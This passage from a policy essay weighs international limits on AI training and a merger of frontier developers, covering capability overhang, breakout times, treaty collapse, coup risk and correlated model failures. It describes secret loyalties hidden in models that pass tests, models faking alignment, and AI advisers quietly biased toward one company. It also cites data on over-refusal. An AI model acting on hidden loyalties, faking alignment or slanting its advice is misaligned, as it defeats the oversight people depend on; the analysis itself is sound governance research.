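Security also achieves less if somebody publishes an equally capable model. Axios reported that Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of its launch. Astral Codex Ten expected open models to match Fable and Mythos within six to 12 months if the trend continued. Most developers who publish their weights are Chinese, so even if a regime without China guarded its own models perfectly, a similar one could be available to everybody within about a year.

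## What happens if the regime collapses

A regime that every country joins and obeys can still end early. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, lists several ways a limit on training could end suddenly. It may expire without renewal, a court may strike it down, or a government may repeal it after a scare about a rival. Astral Codex Ten argues that the biggest risk of moving too slowly under Plan A is that the deal falls apart, and cites arms control agreements that didn't last. Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, the treaty expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

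### What builds up under a restriction

A capability overhang is progress that chips, algorithms and data would allow but a restriction holds back. When the restriction lifts, that progress can arrive at once. An overhang has three main sources. Factories keep making AI chips, which companies can use to serve customers and later switch to training. Researchers keep improving algorithms. The people who know how to train frontier models are still available and can plan runs they are not yet allowed to start. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that companies might use a pause to generate training data for later.

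Suppose governments cap training runs for two years while algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. When the cap ends, the same chips can do the work of 6 × 6 = 36 times as many today. A run of 10^26 operations could then achieve what would now take 3.6 × 10^27.

Developers would also have more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, which would make it 16 times as large after two years. Combined with the efficiency gain, that is a 576-fold increase. The table shows how this figure shrinks if the regime also stops chip production, or slows research so that efficiency only doubles each year (an invented rate). The last column uses the capability scale of Ho and colleagues to convert each total into time at the recent pace of frontier progress.

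| What the regime limits for two years | Gain from algorithms | Gain from new chips | Combined gain | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 36 | 16 | 576 | 23 months |
| Training and research | 4 | 16 | 64 | 15 months |
| Training and chip production | 36 | 1 | 36 | 13 months |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 months |

An overhang therefore adds no progress beyond what would have happened anyway, but it is dangerous because nearly two years of progress could arrive in a few months.

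These totals apply in full only if the regime stops all new frontier models. Under a simple cap, the best lawful model keeps improving as algorithms do, so only the unused chips would cause a sudden jump after a collapse. That jump would be 16-fold if developers were already training at the cap when it took effect. The jump would be larger if the cap were set far below the frontier. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, a developer with enough chips for a run of 10^26 could use 100 times the permitted compute from the day the cap began.

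If the regime collapsed, developers would probably not catch up completely to where they would have been without it. AI Impacts argues that a training run of 10^28 operations would go better for a company that had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. Companies under a cap also miss the revenue, investment and research help that stronger models would have brought, and some of their researchers may leave.

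A commenter on the post thought the overhang was larger for running models than for training them. GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train but can run on about eight, so the chips that trained it could run more than a thousand copies. Every chip made during a restriction increases how many copies of a dangerous model somebody could run once the restriction ends.

### How long a breakout takes

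Breakout time is the time a party needs, after deciding to leave or break an agreement, to train a model beyond the agreed limit. It is roughly the sum of three steps:

breakout time = building + preparation + training

Building means constructing a data centre. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows 12 months. Preparation covers code, data and small test runs. The table assumes a limit of 10^26 operations, H100 chips running at the speed used earlier, and two months of preparation, which is an invented figure.

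| Starting position | Building | Preparation | Training | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 chips but no data centre | 4–12 months | 2 months | 3 months | 9–17 months |
| Data centre with 32,000 chips | None | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| Data centre with 100,000 chips | None | 2 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| The same, with preparation already done | None | None | 1 month | 1 month |

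Building a data centre is usually the longest step, and a party that already has one can skip it. Plan A and Scher and colleagues' agreement both let people keep using existing models, so many of the buildings and chips would still be there. A party without a data centre could save two months by preparing while it built one.

Training would also take less time. A run of 10^26 operations now takes 32,000 chips three months. After two years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, the same chips could achieve the same result in two and a half days.

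Gan models how long a cheating country needs to overtake a rival that has stopped. One country starts six months behind the other, and both pause. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it had been getting about 81% of its progress from the leader's work and has less left to copy as the gap closes. But computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that resumes after one year needs only 8.6 months, and one that resumes after two years needs 5.7. The gap between the two countries' official models stays the same throughout, so it is a poor guide to how much warning the leader would have.

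As the warning time shrinks, the countries must pay for more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, this is worth the cost until about month 19, or about month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If the follower has as many chips as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement cannot begin. The exact dates mean little, because Gan chose the value each country puts on winning. The model is more useful for showing that inspections fast enough for the first year of a pause may be too slow for the third.

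### How earlier treaties ended

Finke examined arms and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement of 2015. None sets criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They mostly cover how a member can leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how messy withdrawal can be. It gave notice in 1993, then changed its mind before the notice period ended. In 2003 it again announced its withdrawal, blaming hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many members do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

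No other country has left that treaty, so an agreement can survive one exit, but it depends on who leaves. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had only two parties and ended when the United States withdrew in 2002. The Washington Naval Treaty let any member end the limits for all by giving notice, and Japan did so. An AI agreement led by the United States and China would probably be more like these two treaties, because neither country could safely stay under a limit for long after the other had left.

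Finke recommends a notice period of four months, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke reasons that a country outside the agreement could build a data centre in four months once it had enough chips for a frontier run, so a member must be able to leave within that time to stay ahead. If no such outsider existed, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

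A short notice period helps a member respond to an outsider, but it gives the other members little time to respond to a departure. A country with 100,000 chips in a working data centre could prepare during the four months' notice and finish its run a month later. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and make a departing state give up its chip clusters, so its breakout time would again include building new ones. This would be a stronger safeguard if the state complied, but a government that has decided to leave has little reason to hand over its chips. They also suggest that countries could place the infrastructure in third countries, where a departing state could not simply keep it.

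Finke would also raise the compute limit in stages instead of removing it at once. The first agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Raising the limit in stages leaves a smaller overhang if the regime collapses. If the limit doubles each year while the supply of chips quadruples, developers could train at four times the limit after two years, compared with 16 times under a fixed limit. However, the gap would grow again if members could not agree that the next stage was safe. A fixed end date also gives companies something to prepare for, and Finke warns that it could become a focus for lobbying.

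### Why collapse could be worse than never consolidating

Without any regime, developers would probably reach the critical level at different times. Chinese companies trail the leading American ones by about seven months, for example. Nobody could learn from a catastrophe, but the followers could learn from a leader's near misses and from methods that had worked.

A long restriction could remove the delays between attempts. Plan A would publish training methods and divide chips more evenly between countries, so if it collapsed, 20 or more developers might restart within weeks of one another. Each would fear that the others had already begun. A joint project that broke up could have a similar effect, because its scientists would take their knowledge home to several countries. There might then be more frontier developers than before the merger.

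Suppose five developers each plan one critical attempt with a 5% risk of catastrophe. If one goes first and succeeds, and its experience halves the risk for the other four, the total risk is about 14%. If all five go at once, none can learn from the others and the total risk is 23%. If haste also raises each developer's risk to 8%, the total is 34%. On these invented numbers, the collapse of a regime that had not made AI any safer would more than double the total risk.

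Although the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, it warns that compute left unused under an international agreement is "dry tinder" that could lead to a very fast rise in capability once the agreement dissolved. It thinks an American slowdown without China could last only about a year, which would leave less time for unused compute to build up. AI Impacts says rapid progress is worst close to dangerous levels of capability, where time is most valuable because researchers have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of the problem.

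Fast progress after a pause is not always more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a single laboratory that resumes with more chips, passes through each level of capability faster, and so spends less time with each dangerous model in use. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance, because the laboratory spends the pause with a more dangerous model already running.

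This result assumes that training a stronger model is equally dangerous at any speed. If training twice as fast more than doubles the monthly danger, catching up could add risk, as Gan acknowledges. That seems likely for a critical attempt, since people would have less time to examine each model before building the next. Gan's model also includes only one laboratory, so it leaves out the danger of many laboratories restarting at once.

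### Whether the time gained is worth the risk

Supporters of a restriction can reply that developers would know more when they restarted than when they stopped. In the example with five developers, suppose safety research during the restriction cuts the risk of each attempt from 5% to 3%. Five simultaneous attempts then carry a total risk of about 14%, the same as if there had been no regime. If the research instead halves the risk of each attempt to 2.5%, the total is about 12%, and the regime has helped even though it collapsed.

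Gan's model of two countries suggests that the gain could be much larger. In the model, racing at full speed gives an 80% chance of catastrophe. If both countries pause for 12 months, continue safety research and then restart, the chance falls to 27%. After a 24-month pause, it is 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from both, but 79% if the second country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes too. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether one success protects everyone, the point on which Scher and Hadshar disagreed.

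In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that even a temporary restriction can be valuable. He doubts that governments could hold back algorithms for decades, but thinks a large coalition could prevent dangerous development for at least a few years. The first years would be the most useful for alignment research, he thinks, provided researchers keep working on real AI systems. He would prefer rules that apply at every new level of capability and let developers continue once they meet the safety standard, and he objects to treating the restriction as one long pause followed by an unchanged race. Such rules would also leave less pent-up progress to be released if the restriction ended.

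A standing joint project could make collapse less likely. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest judging an agreement's stability by how much the first country to defect improves its chance of winning the race. A country that defects from a complete ban competes with rivals that have all stopped, while one that defects from a joint project loses access to the project's models and has to catch up with a working developer that has everyone else's chips.

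Finke considers making such a project a condition for relaxing the limits, with everyone outside it still restricted. But such projects have little precedent, and if the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in place by refusing. The project would also deter small members more than large ones. If most of its data centres were in the United States, an American government that left could seize them and restart with the project's own chips.

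Plan A tries to deal with a collapse through "mutually assured compute destruction". According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, countries would place or design their large data centres so that others could disable or destroy them if the deal collapsed. Carlsmith discusses a similar idea, but warns that attacks on AI projects could lead to war between great powers. Destroying the chips would force every country to rebuild before it could train again, but it would not undo improvements in algorithms. After two years of sixfold annual gains, each rebuilt data centre could do as much as 36 of the old ones could before those gains.

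## How fewer developers concentrate power

If a consolidation regime holds, whoever runs the surviving project will have AI systems that nobody else can match. Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to a single Western project is that it would give a small group too much power, perhaps enough to take over a country permanently. Because this danger comes from the people in charge, it would remain even if the AI did exactly what they wanted.

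### What changes when developers merge

Forethought's essay on a single Western project describes several ways a merger would concentrate power. The simplest is that one organisation would control the chips, staff and models previously divided among several. No other Western organisation would have an equally capable system.

Consolidation would also leave fewer outsiders able to expose misconduct. Finding a hidden flaw in a frontier model takes rare expertise, and most of the people who have it work for frontier developers. They now have a commercial reason to look for faults in competitors' models. After a merger, they would work for the organisation they would be accusing, probably under its secrecy rules.

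A company with rivals has a strong incentive to sell its best models, because customers can go elsewhere. A monopoly could keep its best systems for itself and sell the public weaker ones. The leading companies all have unreleased models even now, but competition limits how long they can hold them back without losing customers.

A president can also supervise one project much more closely than five. Anthropic was able to refuse the defence secretary's demands in February, but the managers of a national project would find it harder to refuse their own government. A company's ability to refuse is an imperfect protection too, because the government can try another company.

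Licensing concentrates power less because several organisations would still own powerful systems. However, a president who can withhold approval has some influence over all of them.

Some evidence comes from AI systems that governments already use. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares several, including IJOP, a Chinese police platform used in Xinjiang, and Sfera, which recognises faces on the Moscow metro. These two were the most centralised, and the study finds that centralised systems suit authoritarian uses because fewer institutions can veto them. But it also finds that fragmented systems, such as the American network of number-plate cameras run by Flock Safety, can be harder to dismantle because nobody is in charge of the whole network. Surveillance tools are a limited guide to frontier developers, though the point about vetoes probably applies to both.

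### How a small group could seize power with AI

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this safeguard by replacing these people. The paper focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. The people most likely to attempt such a coup are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

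A head of state could openly have military AI trained to obey one person instead of the law. A small group could have exclusive access to AI good enough to plan and carry out a coup. Or somebody could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they behaved normally until that person needed them.

*Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, explains how a secret loyalty could spread. Somebody with access to training builds the loyalty into one model. That model helps develop its successors and passes the loyalty on to them. The government and the armed forces then deploy the new models, which pass their tests because they behave as intended. Eventually there may be enough loyal systems in important positions to take control. A coup might not need many of them, since a few battalions have sometimes seized a country after persuading other forces to stay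 out.

A single project would make several of these steps easier. The first model's loyalty would spread more widely, because the government would have no other developer to buy from. If the armed forces bought from five developers, a plotter might control only a fifth of their systems. Detection would also be less likely. If four rival developers each had an independent 20% chance of discovering the loyalty when they tested the model, there would be a 59% chance that at least one would discover it. A merger would remove that chance unless the project let outsiders run the same tests.

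One advantage of a merger is that it leaves fewer leaders who could attempt a coup. Suppose the leader of each of five projects has a 2% chance of trying, and an attempt has a 10% chance of success while the other four projects can resist. The total risk is about 1%. If a merger leaves one leader with the same 2% chance of trying, but an 80% chance of success because there are no rivals, the risk is 1.6%. With these invented numbers, the merger increases the risk of a coup, but it would reduce the risk if that leader's chance of success were below 50%.

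Davidson estimates about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. This is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. Coups almost never occur in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours notes, but every past coup needed many people to cooperate.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government responds to Chinese competition in 2029 by merging all American AI development into "Project Fortress". The leading company, Apex, gets three of the nine seats on the council that runs the project, and supplies the project's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president later tries to block a merger between Apex and another company, the council's economic models predict a collapse and the president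 gives up. The AI advisers have been favouring Apex, but less advanced models cannot detect the bias. By 2035 Apex's executives could take over openly, but they don't need to, because their AI drafts most of the council's proposals and evaluates the options.

The scenario shows how someone could capture a public project from inside while the council kept meeting and voting as usual, but it gives little indication of how likely this is. 80,000 Hours also lists reasons power might stay dispersed. For example, AI progress might be slow enough for other developers to keep up, or strong competition might give the public access to increasingly capable models.

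### How confident Hadshar and Davidson are

Because of these risks, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a single Western project would probably be bad overall. They are more confident that the answer is unclear, and they say no one should feel very sure that centralising would be good.

They accept that they could be wrong about more than China's response. Somebody might find reliable ways to make a single project share its AI and to prevent a coup, although they had seen no convincing plan. Governments might also prove unable to regulate several competing companies, which would make the alternative to a merger worse than they assumed. They think that how well a country carries out either arrangement matters more than which one it chooses. Doing either well requires a competent government, so a country that would regulate several companies badly might also run a single project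 badly.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power alone does not show that people would permanently lose their say. Anyone who predicts this must also explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. The case against a single project therefore depends on whether checks on it would work.

### Checks on a centralised project

Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project could do only pre-training and safety testing, then share models almost as good as its best with several private companies. Those companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them. Legislators could also forbid the project to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. Customers would keep many of the benefits of competition, but the companies would still depend on the project for every new model.

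Outside auditors could look for secret loyalties and other abuses. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes independent oversight bodies with the power to demand evidence, and expiry dates for any authority that institutions give to AI. It also recommends publicly owned AI infrastructure, so that governments and citizens don't depend entirely on companies. A monopoly is hard to audit if only its newest model is capable enough to detect a secret loyalty, because the auditors then have to rely on a model that may share that loyalty. With several developers, they could use a competitor's model.

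Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such checks would last, and ask what would stop a project from ignoring them once it was powerful enough. A company with rivals loses money if it stops selling good models, but a monopoly would share its models only because a policy required it, and its leaders might get that policy changed. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar added that existing checks developed over centuries to work at human speed. A court that takes months to hear a case might be too slow to stop a vast AI workforce that can finish its plans in days.

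This objection is serious for checks that exist only in law, but weaker when somebody outside the project can physically stop the project. Belfield describes chips that would begin a large training run only after several parties had each approved it with a cryptographic signature, giving each a veto. Other chips could slow down or stop unless a signed certificate was regularly renewed. The project's leaders could not remove these controls by changing a policy. But chip designers still have to develop such features, and a project with superhuman engineers might eventually find a way around them or build its own chips. The outside parties would have to use their vetoes before then.

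Control by several countries could combine legal and physical checks. In its plan for an international project, Forethought argues that each member would insist on safeguards because it feared domination by the others. Forethought also assumes that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so a majority is much less likely to want authoritarian power than any one leader is. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting it, the chance that at least five did would be less than 0.1%.

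The plan doesn't fully provide this protection, because the United States would have most of the votes and half the data centres. An American president who wanted to take over would not need a majority of the other leaders to agree. To stop the takeover, those leaders would have to use their kill switches in time or refuse to help unlock the encrypted model. The plan's author accepts that concentrated power is a disadvantage of the project compared with well-regulated private companies.

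### The case for a public project

Supporters of public control can reply that a few companies already have this power, and that their owners answer to very few people. Ackerman argues that the public cannot tell whether executives' warnings of extinction are sincere, because it cannot see inside the laboratories. He also notes that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 for being "not consistently candid in his communications". Altman returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board's formal power therefore had little effect without the employees' support. Employees will have less influence over any developer as AI does more of their work.

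Anthropic's share structure shows how few people can control a leading developer. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's stock market filing created a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold this share through a company of their own and could keep control even after giving away 98% of their other shares. The filing states that public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

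Another single share lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. The trust is meant to keep the company to its public mission. Its four current trustees, who include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, will choose the fifth themselves, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The seven founders and four trustees therefore elect essentially the whole board, and voters have no say in who these 11 people are.

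The structure includes some checks. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve one particular director chosen by the trust and let employees decide. But KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. A founder can therefore help challenge one of the trust's choices.

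The founders designed this structure partly to resist investors who might put profit before safety, and it may do that well. But it still leaves decisions that could affect everyone to people the public did not choose and cannot remove. Belfield therefore ranks private companies below both national and allied projects on legitimacy, meaning how widely people accept a project as fair and how broadly it shares the benefits.

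Belfield does, however, consider a national project the most open to abuse of power, followed by private companies and then an allied project, because several governments would make the allied project's decisions. These rankings are only his judgements, but it is useful to separate the right to make decisions from the risk of abuse. An elected government has a better claim than a company to make decisions for everybody, but it also commands an army and a police force. Anthropic's founders have neither, and they face competitors, courts and a government that made the company withdraw two models in June. If the government owned the only frontier developer, no outside body would have comparable power over that developer.

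Keeping developers separate doesn't guarantee that power will stay dispersed. If one company automates AI research first, its lead could grow until it has as much power as a merged project, with no elected official in charge. Hadshar and Davidson would try to prevent this by requiring the leader to sell cheap access to nearly its best models, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. If governments won't enforce such rules, a lawful public project monitored by several countries might be safer.

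### How much added dictatorship risk would cancel the benefit

Consolidation may reduce the risk of losing control to AI while increasing the risk of a lasting dictatorship. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the first effect outweighs the second, but say they have not modelled it. A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. The expected harm is

H = T + (1 − T) × D × w

where T is the chance that people lose control to AI, D is the chance of a lasting dictatorship if they keep control, and w is how bad the dictatorship would be compared with losing control. If the two are equally bad, w is 1.

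Suppose that without consolidation T is 20% and D is 10%, and that w is 1. The expected harm is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28. If consolidation cuts T to 15%, the harm is still 0.28 when

0.15 + 0.85 × D = 0.28

which gives D = 15.3%. A rise of about five percentage points in the risk of dictatorship would therefore cancel a fall of five points in the risk of losing control.

The table gives the break-even value of D for other assumptions, starting from 10% each time. The 10% comes from Davidson's estimate for coups, although a coup may not lead to a lasting dictatorship and a dictatorship can arise without a coup. The last row uses the earlier example of an American merger that reduces the number of developers from 20 to 12.

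| Fall in the risk of losing control | Dictatorship equally bad | Half as bad | A quarter as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% to 7% | 11% | 12% | 14% |
| 20% to 15% | 15% | 21% | 33% |
| 64% to 46% | 40% | 73% | No value is high enough |

Hadshar and Davidson's low estimate of the risk from misalignment puts them closest to the first row, where a rise of one to four percentage points in the risk of dictatorship is enough to make consolidation harmful. Someone who believes the last row could accept a large increase in that risk. People who agree about the danger of a coup can therefore still disagree about a single project, because they differ on how dangerous AI is and how much a merger would help.

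The value of w is also disputed. People might survive a dictatorship and eventually overthrow it, while a misaligned AI might leave no survivors. But 80,000 Hours expects AI-enabled rule to reinforce itself, because rulers could use their AI to stay in power. A more permanent dictatorship would bring w closer to 1.

The calculation treats the two risks as separate, but an attempted coup could lead to losing control to AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily use people to supervise it, which would give a misaligned system an opportunity to take power itself. Suppose consolidation raises the chance of an attempted coup by ten percentage points, and one attempt in five leads to loss of control. In the example where consolidation cuts the risk of losing control from 20% to 15%, that risk would instead fall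 only to 17%, and the break-even risk of dictatorship would drop from 15% to 13%.

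## Lost diversity and failures that strike everywhere at once

Even if its leaders never abused their power, a merged project could be worse at noticing its own mistakes. It would probably have fewer independent lines of safety research, and no domestic rival to test its models. A merger could also leave most banks, hospitals and ministries running the same model, so a flaw in it would appear in all of them at once. Both risks depend on how different the developers were before they merged, because companies that use similar methods and data may already share their mistakes.

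### A simple model of shared causes

Correlated failure is the failure of several systems from one shared cause, so that they go wrong together. For example, every developer might rely on an alignment method that stops working at the same level of capability. The formula for independent attempts leaves this out. To include it, suppose that with probability c all n projects share one fate, so that they all succeed or all fail, and that otherwise their attempts are independent. The total risk is then

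c·p + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − p)^n)

With five attempts at a 5% risk each and c at 0.5, the total risk is about 14%, compared with 23% for independent projects. In this model, c is also the correlation between any two projects' failures, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). The table shows how the total risk changes with c.

| c | At least one of five fails | All five fail | Fall in total risk if one attempt replaces five |
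|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% | under 0.001% | 17.6 points |
| 0.25 | 18.2% | 1.3% | 13.2 points |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 2.5% | 8.8 points |
| 0.75 | 9.4% | 3.8% | 4.4 points |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | none |

The last column assumes, as Scher does, that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If one aligned AI could instead protect everyone, a catastrophe would require all five projects to fail, and merging them into a single attempt would raise the risk to 5%. That is an increase of almost five percentage points if the projects are independent, but only 2.5 points at c = 0.5.

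If today's developers would fail for the same reasons, merging them sacrifices less diversity but also removes less risk. When their failures are perfectly correlated (c = 1), the five developers are already in effect one project.

### Programs written apart that failed together

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with N-version programming. In this method, several people separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. It works well only if the versions give wrong answers on different inputs.

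Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work, required each version to pass 200 trial cases, and then ran every version on a million more. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time.

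But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two cases, eight versions failed at once. About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which causes errors when a computer rounds its numbers. Using programmers from different universities did not prevent common faults, which appeared in programs from both. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may simply be harder, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places.

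The programs were short and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the exact numbers may not apply to other software. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of making inaccurate statements about it.

The published counts also show that a weak correlation has little effect on the total risk. Shared faults made joint failures ten times as common, but reduced the number of cases where at least one version failed by only an eighth, from the roughly 18,800 expected if failures were independent to about 16,500. If AI developers' failures were as weakly correlated as those of these programs, reducing the number of attempts would keep most of its benefit, but multiplying together the failure rates of several safeguards would badly underestimate the chance that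 all of them fail.

Testing cannot show how independent critical attempts would be of one another. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence for software that must almost never fail, and that expert judgement is not enough to justify assuming it. Critical attempts are even harder to test, because they cannot be run safely in a laboratory as that software can.

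### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models are easier to compare because researchers can ask hundreds of them the same question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

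More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for chance agreement. Part of the trend could come from errors in the tests, because when an answer key is wrong, good models that give the same correct answer are all marked wrong. But if the trend is mostly real, different developers' models will make more correlated mistakes by the time of the critical attempts than they do now.

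Kim and colleagues found that sharing a maker raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only two to seven percentage points. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a similarly small effect among 15 newer models. On a mixture of tests, the correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. On this evidence, having several companies adds little variety beyond having several models. But a merged project might run only one model, which would also remove the variety that comes from having several.

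Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. Calculations from the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would miss only 2.3%. The true figure is uncertain with only 17 cases, but one would expect such an excess if some causes affect every model at once, as in the simple model with c. Measuring models two at a time can therefore miss the shared failures that matter most.

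Adding models to a vote does not necessarily make it more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote could not identify which one was right.

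The correlation can be even stronger when models predict events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

If misalignment were as correlated between companies as the errors Chen measured, five attempts with a 5% risk each would carry a total risk of about 15%, close to the example with c at 0.5. With the forecasting figure, the total would be 9%. But none of these studies measured misalignment. Two models can miss the same mathematics problem because it is hard and still have quite different goals, so the studies make a high c plausible but don't establish its value.

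The methods developers use to align models are more direct evidence. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, took seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven conditions would defeat each one. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. People rate the model's answers, another AI rates them, or a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. According to Dung and Mai, all three could fail under the same five conditions:

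- the model becomes too capable for its supervisor, or improves in a sudden jump
- it learns early in training to fake good behaviour
- narrow training on something harmful, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it
- what it learns in alignment training carries over badly to new situations

This argument rests on reasoning rather than an experiment, and the authors call it highly exploratory. But it gives a concrete reason to expect developers to fail together, since companies that differ in many other ways rely on some of the same techniques.

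### Fewer lines of research and fewer outside testers

Similar developers can also waste effort by making the same choices. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how this can happen even when the shared choice is a good one. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking but gives both the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best person left on its list.

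If two firms use the same algorithm to rank job candidates, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it ranked the candidates itself, it would often get its own first choice, which can be better on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, at some level of accuracy each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two would make better hires in total if both used their own judgement. This loss can occur without a sudden shock, and it disappears if the algorithm is nearly perfect.

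Kim and colleagues ran a related experiment with real résumés. Twenty simulated firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people independently at random. But the harm may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the total loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

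If one committee ranks every idea for making AI safe, it may fund several versions of its favourite and neglect another idea that seems unlikely to work but would have. Five companies with separate committees would probably fund a wider range of ideas. Some of their work might overlap, but two laboratories can usefully work on the same idea.

Competition can also narrow research. Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to pay for safer methods that make their models less capable, because they would fall behind competitors. One example is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. Dung and Mai suggest that a well-funded public project might be better placed to try it. A merger could add a line of research that no company would pursue alone, if the merged project were not in a race.

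Outside testing is harder to replace. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier to trick out of their safeguards than OpenAI's own reasoning models. In some tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time. Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than OpenAI's o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

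Neither company found a seriously misaligned model. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests mostly confirmed problems OpenAI was already working on, but that some covered areas it had not focused on, such as whistleblowing. The exercise covered only released models, and a critical attempt could go wrong before release. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that it is working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes a possible next step. If the two companies merged, neither would have the other as an outside tester.

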